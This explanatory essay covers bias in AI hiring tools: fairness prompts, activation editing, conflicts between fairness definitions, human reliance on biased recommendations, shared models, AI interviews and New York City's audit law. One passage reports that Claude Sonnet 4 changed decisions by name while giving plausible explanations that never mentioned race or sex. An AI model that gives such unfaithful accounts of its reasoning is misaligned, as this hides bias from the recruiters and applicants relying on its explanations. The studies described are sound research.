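The researchers in Japan tried a more direct instruction, telling the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's advantage fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested only one wording, and another might work better.

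### Why fairness prompts fail in realistic tests

Some earlier studies found that a simple instruction could remove bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write.

The researchers used up to 120 real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names to signal race and sex. Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a long statement of principles. Two of the four explicitly warned against both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

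With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page and, in some cases, the job's location. When the prompt included Meta's details, three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) recommended interviews for Black candidates about 7 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates. Across all the models and instructions tested, the largest gap was about 15 points.

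Whenever realistic details produced a clear bias, it favoured Black candidates and women, though the gender gaps were usually smaller than the racial ones. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those statements. A prompt about a job in Texas at Palantir, a data analysis company, produced gaps in the same direction.

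Changing the format could also hide the problem temporarily. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gaps shrank to 0–4 points. They grew again, to 5–8 points, when the prompt said that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview. These two tests used an older version of Claude instead of Claude Sonnet 4.

The company details may have had part of their effect by making the models stricter. One open-weight model, Mistral Small, accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt but only 40% with Meta's details. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline cases that a name could change. This would be another reason to distrust the simple test, because employers with many applicants reject most of them.

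Reading the models' explanations did not expose the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They then examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

In one example, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" because her 20 years of mostly military and government IT experience would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly military and governmental. Each explanation looks reasonable, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

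### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed how the models processed race and sex. As an LLM reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Differences between, say, Black and white names tend to show up as movement in a particular direction within these numbers. The researchers used a method called affine concept editing, which has four steps:

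1. Run invented texts about people from two groups through the model and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups, adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move its activations to the midpoint, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

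The last step uses this formula, in which *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction, *p* is the position of *v* along it, and *b* is the midpoint:

edited activation = *v* − (*p* − *b*) × *u*

Suppose white names average 5 along the race direction and Black names average 1, so the midpoint is 3. CVs at 4.6 and 0.8 would both move to 3. Their activations would not change in any other direction.

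The table gives the average racial gap, in percentage points, across the four fairness instructions. A positive gap is in favour of Black candidates and a negative gap is in favour of white ones.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 |
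| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 |

Editing also worked when a college rather than a name suggested the applicant's race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small each favoured applicants from the historically Black institutions by 7.6 points, and editing reduced both gaps to about 2 points or less. The race direction came from separate, invented texts, so this is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' reputations.

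The averages hide some failures. With one fairness instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men. In the college test, the same model went from favouring Black candidates to favouring white ones by 4.5 points under another instruction. With so few CVs, some of this may be chance.

Editing can also change how many candidates the model accepts. When the prompt included details about Meta, editing raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 48% to 67% for white candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that wouldn't explain why the rate also rose for Black candidates, whom the model already favoured. They did not test whether the edited models chose better-qualified people. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, editing lowered Mistral Small's score by only 0.1 percentage points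 but Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7.

A model may also retain information about gender after an edit has changed its output. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), researchers edited Llama 2 7B to replace one gender with the other. A common method, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, made the new gender more probable than the original 93% of the time. But a newly trained classifier could still identify the original gender from the edited activations with 99% accuracy. With the paper's own method, accuracy was 63%, compared with 78% for the unedited model. That method also made the person's profession harder to identify. A hiring model needs information about professions, so removing gender more thoroughly could make it worse at assessing candidates.

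Employers that use a commercial model through its developer's service can't edit its activations, but the developer could, and so could a vendor that runs an open-weight model. The tests by Karvonen and Marks covered two races, two sexes and one field of work, without detailed job descriptions, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Their method is the most promising of these fixes, but anyone who uses it would have to test it again on their own model and vacancies.

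### Adjusting scores and cut-offs

The most direct way to equalise outcomes is to change the scores after the model has produced them. Within-group scoring converts each applicant's score to a percentile among people of the same group. A woman who outscores 90% of women gets the same result as a man who outscores 90% of men, even if her raw score is 74 and his is 80. Choosing the top 10% of each group gives equal selection rates and keeps the model's ranking within each group.

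The US Employment Service once adjusted scores by ethnicity on its General Aptitude Test Battery, an employment test from the 1940s. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping it, because otherwise the test would wrongly reject more minority applicants, but Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Using a lower cut-off for one group carries a similar legal risk, since two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their race or sex.

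For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring tests in April 2019. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own tests. Those that made concrete claims focused on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule.

Two of the vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, described their method in detail. They build a model and compare its selection rates for different groups. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, they remove features that correlate strongly with the protected characteristic, or give them less weight, and test it again. The vendors use applicants' race and sex while developing the model, but the finished model doesn't take them as inputs, so it applies the same formula to everyone. This reduces the risk of a disparate treatment claim. To the researchers' knowledge,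 no court had ruled on the practice.

The vendors reported that removing features could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. However, removing a feature also discards any information it gave about ability, so the model may rank people less accurately within each group. In theory, within-group scoring, which is banned, would reduce accuracy less.

The law may also push employers towards such tuning. Even if a test with a disparate impact predicts job performance, an applicant can win by showing that the employer could have used an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. Raghavan and colleagues argue that software makes such alternatives easy to find, so an employer that doesn't look for one could be liable.

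Passing the four-fifths rule is a limited achievement, however. Federal guidelines require employers to prove that a test predicts job performance only when it has a disparate impact, so a vendor that tunes a model to close the gap also removes that requirement. A test could then pass while ranking men accurately and women almost at random. The result also depends on who applies, so a model tuned on recent graduates seeking sales jobs in Michigan might fail the rule with people applying for warehouse work in New York. Pymetrics used this kind of tuning, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in some positions.

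### Why no fix meets every definition of fairness

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified by the employer's measure. A tool accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 | 70 |
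| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

The tool makes errors at the same rate for both sexes, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But its impact ratio is 0.31 / 0.45, or 0.69, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The women it selects are also less likely to be qualified than the men, so a manager who trusted its choices would be disappointed by the women more often.

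Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind this conflict while studying software that predicts reoffending. In hiring terms, it is:

*f* = *q* / (1 − *q*) × (1 − *s*) / *s* × *t*

Here *f* is the share of unqualified applicants the tool accepts, *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified, *s* is the share of selected applicants who are qualified, and *t* is the share of qualified applicants the tool accepts. If *s* and *t* are the same for two groups but *q* differs, *f* must differ too.

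If the tool still accepted 80% of qualified women but only 4.3% of unqualified women instead of 10%, selected women would be as likely to be qualified as selected men. To equalise the selection rates, it would instead have to accept more unqualified women. The next table compares the options, with the men's results unchanged.

| What the employer equalises | Women selected | Qualified women accepted | Unqualified women accepted | Selected women who are qualified | Impact ratio |
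|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 310 | 80% | 10% | 77% | 0.69 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 270 | 80% | 4.3% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Selection rates | 450 | At most 100% | At least 21% | At most 67% | 1.00 |

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability of being qualified. The paper considered three conditions. First, the probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that about 70% of the women and 70% of the men given a probability of 0.7 are qualified. Second, qualified people should have the same average probability in both groups. Third, unqualified people should also have the same average probability in both groups.

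A tool can meet all three conditions only if both groups contain the same share of qualified people or if it predicts perfectly. It can come close only if one of those situations is approximately true. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human recruiters. Even perfect prediction wouldn't satisfy the four-fifths rule in the example, because the tool would select 50% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.60.

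All these calculations take the employer's measure of a qualified applicant as correct. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that if performance reviews are biased, a model trained on them can appear to pass a fairness test because the test uses the same reviews.

Suppose that 500 of the women could do the job, the same number as among the men, but that supervisors rate only 300 of them as qualified. The tool accepts 240 of those 300. If it treats the other 200 like everyone else rated unqualified, it accepts 10% of them, or 20 women. It therefore accepts 260 of the 500 capable women, or 52%, compared with 80% of capable men. The employer's records would still show equal error rates. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the ratings against other evidence of how well women do the work.

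## Why is the bias called socio-technical?

Researchers call hiring bias socio-technical because the harm depends on people and organisations as well as on software. People choose what the model should predict, applicants decide whether to apply, and recruiters and employers decide how to use the model's scores. Two companies could therefore run the same software and treat women quite differently. The penalty for the word "women's" was a fault in Amazon's models, but it could keep a woman from getting a job only if a recruiter acted on the rankings.

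The modest version of this claim is that changing the people or the procedures can change the harm even if the software stays the same. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) go further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, arguing that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment, and that calling a piece of software fair is a category error. Experiments can test the modest version, but the stronger one is mainly a view about what "fair" means.

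### The five traps

Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and to ignore its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps", or mistakes that follow from this habit. Their main example is software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial, but all five also occur in hiring.

A designer who tests only part of the system falls into the framing trap. Suppose a model recommends 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and recruiters then interview 24 of the recommended men and 15 of the recommended women. The impact ratio is 1.00 for the software but 0.63 for the interviews. Judges likewise follow risk scores only some of the time, so a guarantee about the scores doesn't extend to their decisions. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers include at least one human element, such as the recruiter's choice, in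 the system they test.

Even an audit of the whole process can miss problems if it reports only totals. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a semi-automated, seven-stage process in public employment. The audit used about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The overall results looked equal, but there were disparities by salary, age and between combinations of groups.

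The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't suit. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. In hiring, a vendor might equalise men's and women's selection rates in a model for call-centre jobs, assuming that equal shares of male and female applicants can do the work. If the vendor reuses this correction for crane operators, and a smaller share of women than men applying have the required licence, that assumption is wrong.

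People fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. A formula can't determine which mistakes matter most. When software screens CVs, wrongly rejecting a capable applicant ends her chances, while wrongly advancing a weak one only leads to an unnecessary interview. Measures of outcomes also don't capture the reasons for a decision. An employer that dismisses someone because of her race breaks the law, but dismissing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Ideas of fairness also change through politics and court cases, but a definition written into software stays the same until someone changes it.

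The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. Applicants who learn that software scores their CVs may copy phrases from the advert, so those phrases no longer distinguish good candidates from weak ones. An employer may come to care most about whatever the tool measures, such as how long a person is likely to stay. New technology can also strengthen one side in an existing dispute. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines to argue over who had authority to interpret the results. A company's head office could similarly use scores to overrule local managers.

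Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the best remedy must be technical. Suppose few women apply to be warehouse supervisors because the company announces shifts only a day in advance. A fairer ranking won't help the women who never applied, but announcing shifts earlier might. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider this trap first, and to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary.

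The traps are a useful checklist, but they don't show how large each problem is or when a designer has considered enough. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They also say people should strongly resist a new technology when its setting is too complex to model. In hiring, following that advice could preserve a human process that discriminates more than the software would.

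### Saying who is harmed, and how

Calling a system biased is often too vague to guide a remedy. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that the reasons given for studying it were often vague or inconsistent, and that the methods for measuring or reducing it matched those reasons poorly. The paper asks researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to take into account the experience of the people affected.

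"The model associates engineering with men" would not meet this standard. A better statement would be: "The model ranks qualified women below the cut-off for engineering interviews because their CVs mention women's societies. These women lose interviews for a reason unrelated to the job." This version identifies an allocative harm and the people who suffer it, and it includes specific claims that readers can check, such as whether the employer uses the cut-off.

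### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

The usual advice to employers is to have a person review the software's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers correct racial bias in those recommendations. They recruited people in the US through Prolific, an online research panel, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them.

Participants chose candidates for jobs paying either about $110,000–135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner, or about $30,000–35,000, such as housekeeper. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the CVs belonged to white men and two to Black, Hispanic or Asian men with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Each remaining decision therefore favoured one group by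 two to one.

Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the next three, they saw simulated neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias towards white men on the preferences of three real language models that match CVs to job descriptions. They also tested the reverse bias.

The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white men, and the estimated chance that a participant did.

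| Recommendations | AI, higher-paid jobs | People, higher-paid jobs | AI, lower-paid jobs | People, lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

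When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it most of the time. The AI influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor. In the higher-paid jobs, they were still about 45% less likely to favour white men when the AI recommended only non-white men.

The experiment may exaggerate how closely recruiters would follow a biased tool. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie. They also saw each level of bias for only one vacancy, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who works with the same tool for months might notice one, and has more reason to care about the result. But a busy recruiter may spend even less time on each CV.

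Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test on race and status before they chose candidates. This appeared to make them about 13% more likely to favour Black and Hispanic men for higher-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the test is unproven as a remedy. When participants chose between white and Asian men, the main change was a lower preference for Asian men in lower-paid jobs.

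These results count against reading "socio-technical" to mean that the software matters less than the people. The participants mostly passed on whatever bias the recommendations contained, so neutral recommendations would have removed most of it. In other work, people follow algorithms much less closely. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which judges frequently departed from an AI's recommendations and radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Because responses vary this much, an employer would have to measure how its own recruiters respond.

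### When many employers use the same model

If one employer wrongly rejects a woman, she can usually apply to another, but this helps less if both employers use the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker.

Suppose capable men and women each apply to five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of the men and 30% of the women. If the five models make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a particular woman is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five employers use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 30%.

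| | Capable men rejected by all five | Capable women rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | Fewer than 1 | About 2 |
| One shared model | 200 | 300 |

The average woman receives 1.5 wrongful rejections in both cases, but with the shared model, 300 women receive all of them. An audit of one employer would not detect the difference, because that employer's impact ratio among capable applicants would be 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.88, whether or not the other four used the same software.

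Most real markets probably fall between these extremes. Employers that use the same LLM may write different prompts, and its answers can vary between requests. In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani found that systems trained on the same data produced more homogeneous outcomes, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The method of adaptation significantly affected how often the same people lost out. These tests did not follow job seekers between employers, so they can't show how many people a shared hiring model excludes.

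Sharing a model can also waste talent, even if the model is better than what each employer used before. If recruiters at two employers each wrongly reject 20% of capable applicants, independently of each other, 4% of capable applicants (0.2 × 0.2) are rejected by both. If both employers switch to the same model, which wrongly rejects only 10%, each makes fewer mistakes, but the share rejected by both rises to 10%.

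Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove more generally that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them separately. This can happen under normal conditions, without any sudden failure of the algorithm. The proof does not address discrimination.

How much quality suffers depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of shared algorithms. Individuals can be seriously harmed even when the total loss is small. The five employers in the first example might lose very little if they filled every vacancy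 with capable people, but the same 300 women would still have no interviews.

Employers' use of shared models is the clearest theoretical support for the modest socio-technical claim. The same software shuts out far more people when five employers use it than when one does, so the harm can't be calculated from the software alone.

### The case for algorithms

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg and others, argues instead that, with the right safeguards, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect and correct than human judgement does.

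A recruiter may not know why she preferred one applicant, or may not admit it, and she would notice if an auditor showed her the same CV under 300 names. An auditor can run that test on a model in an afternoon, and can also examine the training data and the outcome the model learned to predict. The maker can then correct a fault for every future applicant, whereas an employer would have to change the habits of each recruiter.

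This is a strong argument, but the advantage of software over human judgement is also partly socio-technical, because it depends on somebody keeping records and letting auditors use them. Amazon could inspect its models and find the penalty for the word "women's", while the applicants knew nothing about it.

### Screening CVs

Some field evidence suggests that algorithms can widen opportunity. At the large US company that Li and colleagues studied, a standard model trained on hiring outcomes would have interviewed fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did. The researchers also built a model that deliberately explores, meaning that it gives extra credit to applicants about whom it has little information. Its score is:

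score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is higher for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant with a familiar background has a predicted chance of 12% and an uncertainty of 1 percentage point. Another, from a college the company has seldom recruited from, has a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 4 points. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model scores them at about 14 and 18, and selects the second for an interview. The result of that interview then helps the model assess similar applicants.

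| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models also chose a larger share of women than the recruiters had. The exploring model increased the shares of women and of Black and Hispanic applicants even when the researchers hid applicants' sex, race and ethnicity from it.

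The results for the models come from a simulation using past applications. The company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so the researchers estimated their chance of being hired from similar applicants who did get interviews. Hiring also depends on the company's judgement, which may be biased. The preference for unfamiliar applicants fades as the model gathers data, so the gains would last only if those applicants did well.

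The two models learned from the same company's records but had opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The difference came from the designers' choice to value learning as well as immediate success. This is good evidence that it matters who sets a model's goal, though the designers implemented their choice through a technical change to the scoring formula.

Other studies compared algorithms with recruiters in real hiring. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites research by Pisanelli in which the gap between men's and women's interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller with automated CV screening than with manual screening by recruiters. In Cowgill's (2020) study of CV screening at a technology firm, letting the algorithm override human decisions affected both how often candidates accepted jobs and how productive they were, according to Jabarian and Henkel. Avery, Ip and colleagues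 (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, list Cowgill's study among the evidence that algorithms may improve the quality and diversity of hiring.

### Scoring recorded interviews

Avery and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,296 people who applied for real US jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. They invited most of the applicants to record answers to five set questions, with no interviewer present. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the interviews separately.

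The next table compares the top 10% of candidates according to each. The minority figures cover mainly Black and Hispanic applicants. White and Asian applicants are not counted as underrepresented, because both groups are well represented in technology jobs.

| Group | Men | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a scored interview | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top 10% | 63% | 30% |
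| AI's top 10% | 42% | 42% |

The AI's shortlist was much more favourable to women and minorities, but the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the mix of people who had completed interviews. The table alone can't establish which was fairer, because that depends on who the best candidates were.

To find out, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers considered both scores together, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

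The AI may therefore have judged the applicants better. But if some of them found work with employers that used the same scoring tool, high scores could have helped them get the jobs those scores seemed to predict. More than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used the interview platform. Finding a job also depends on other employers' preferences, not only on ability.

The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, which could reveal an applicant's sex or race. This may explain some of the difference. If so, an employer could get part of the benefit by giving its recruiters transcripts, without using AI scores.

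The recorded interviews had a separate effect before anyone scored them. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to different next steps and measured how many continued:

| Next step | Applicants who continued |
|---|---|
| Confirm interest by clicking a link | 85% |
| Live online interview | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The remaining pool was about 5 points more male than the pool of people who only had to confirm their interest. In another experiment, 606 people with relevant skills imagined receiving an invitation. They rated recorded interviews less fair than live ones (6.6 versus 7.8 out of 10) and thought the employer had invited more competitors when the interview was recorded.

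An employer that adopted the whole package would put some women off and then score the remaining women higher. An audit of the scores alone would detect only the second effect. This is an example of the ripple effect trap, and the evidence for it is unusually good because the researchers assigned the interview formats at random. In this study, the scoring effect was larger, lowering the share of men at the top of the shortlist by about 21 percentage points compared with the recruiters' scores.

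### Interviews by an AI agent

Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters reviewed each applicant's interview and test results and decided whom to hire.

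Applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a human, an increase of 12%. They were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job after a month. About 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

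In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. This is encouraging, but the survey measured applicants' perceptions, and a biased scoring system could seem fair to the people it rejects. The higher offer rate covers all applicants together, so it doesn't show whether women gained more than men.

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian and Henkel disclose that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm after the study.

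Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the AI did better because it kept to a more consistent structure and drew out more relevant information. In their experiment, software gathered the evidence and people judged it, whereas in the experiment by Avery and colleagues, software judged the answers. Results from one arrangement may not apply to the other, even if employers call both "AI interviews".

### Can the socio-technical claim be tested?

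An employer could test the modest version by changing the software and the procedure separately. Suppose it randomly assigns vacancies to a biased model or a corrected one. It also randomly decides whether recruiters see the scores before or after they read the CVs. The results might be:

| Gap between men's and women's interview rates | Biased model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters see the scores first | 10 points | 2 points |
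| Recruiters read the CVs first | 4 points | 2 points |

Correcting the model removes 8 points of the gap in one procedure but only 2 in the other, so the harm from the biased model depends on how recruiters use it, as the claim predicts. If the correction removed 8 points in both procedures, the order in which recruiters saw the scores would not affect how much harm the model did. If it removed nothing in either, the employer would need to look for the cause elsewhere.

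Wilson and colleagues came fairly close to this design, because they varied both the recommendations and whether participants took the association test first. The recommendations had a much larger effect, which supports correcting the software, at least when reviewers have little time and no strong reason to disagree with its recommendations. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the interview format changed who stayed in the process, which is a reason to examine the rest of the hiring process as well.

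No experiment can test the stronger version, which rules out calling software fair at all. If a model scores the same CV lower with the word "women's" on it, some people will call the model unfair and others will call the hiring system unfair, but they agree about what happened. The stronger version still has a practical use. Selbst and colleagues warn that calling software "fair" encourages people to reuse it in settings where it may not work. A vendor that avoids the label has to explain which jobs, applicants and users it tested the software with.

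The term "socio-technical" can become as vague as "bias", because almost every technology depends on people. It becomes useful when someone names the decision that causes the harm, such as a manager's choice to interview only the top 20 candidates, and shows that changing that decision would reduce the harm.

### Does the label excuse the makers of faulty software?

A vendor could use the socio-technical argument to avoid blame by saying that it only supplied scores and the employer chose the cut-off. The employer could reply that it only followed the scores. If everyone contributed to the harm, it may seem that nobody in particular has to correct it.

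Selbst and colleagues instead address their argument to designers, whom they ask to study how people will use a tool, state its limits, run pilot studies and sometimes decide not to build it. The results of Wilson and colleagues also weaken the vendor's excuse. Participants reproduced nearly all of a moderate bias, so a vendor can't assume that a human reviewer will catch the tool's mistakes.

In the invented test above, the vendor could have cut the gap from 10 points to 2 by correcting the model. The employer could have cut it from 10 to 4 by having recruiters read the CVs first. These reductions, 8 points and 6, add up to more than the whole gap because either party could have prevented much of the same harm. Each party is no less responsible because the other could also have acted.

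## Do the law and compulsory audits hold anyone responsible?

The law and compulsory audits have rarely held anyone responsible. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, but few employers publish one, and state auditors have called the city's enforcement ineffective. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched US lawsuit over hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that a vendor can be liable for discrimination as the agent of the employers that use its tools. The case has not reached trial, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

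### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools". Under the definition quoted in *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), such a tool is any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation. This output must substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion.

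An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The auditor must be independent, and the published summary must give the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios by sex and race. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, two of the main subjects of the Workday case.

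The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a retailer might use software to rank applicants before a recruiter reads their CVs. If the retailer considers the ranking no more important than the recruiter's opinion, it can conclude that it needs no audit.

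That test does not account for the possibility that people follow recommendations closely, as participants did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. A ranking can therefore largely determine who gets an interview, even if the employer officially treats it as one factor among several.

The fines are small for a large company. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used one tool without an audit for 30 days could owe up to $44,000.

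### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation that the researchers call "null compliance".

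Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. But employers with poor results have more reason not to publish, so the published audits may overstate how many tools pass. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of the tools pass the four-fifths rule while 40 fail. If 15 of the employers with passing tools publish their results, and only one of those with failing tools does, 94% of the published audits will show a pass.

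For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the tools it covers until most companies considered their own exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. These problems could plausibly explain why few audits have been published, though 16 interviews can't establish how common each problem is.

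In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas DCWP had found one. The 17 possible violations were signs of non-compliance, not legal rulings, and one company could account for several of them.

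DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Enforcement that relies on complaints will tend to miss these employers, because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know that software screened her and has no reason to complain. Mills reports that the city also sometimes sent complaints to the wrong place, and that its reviews of posted audits were superficial.

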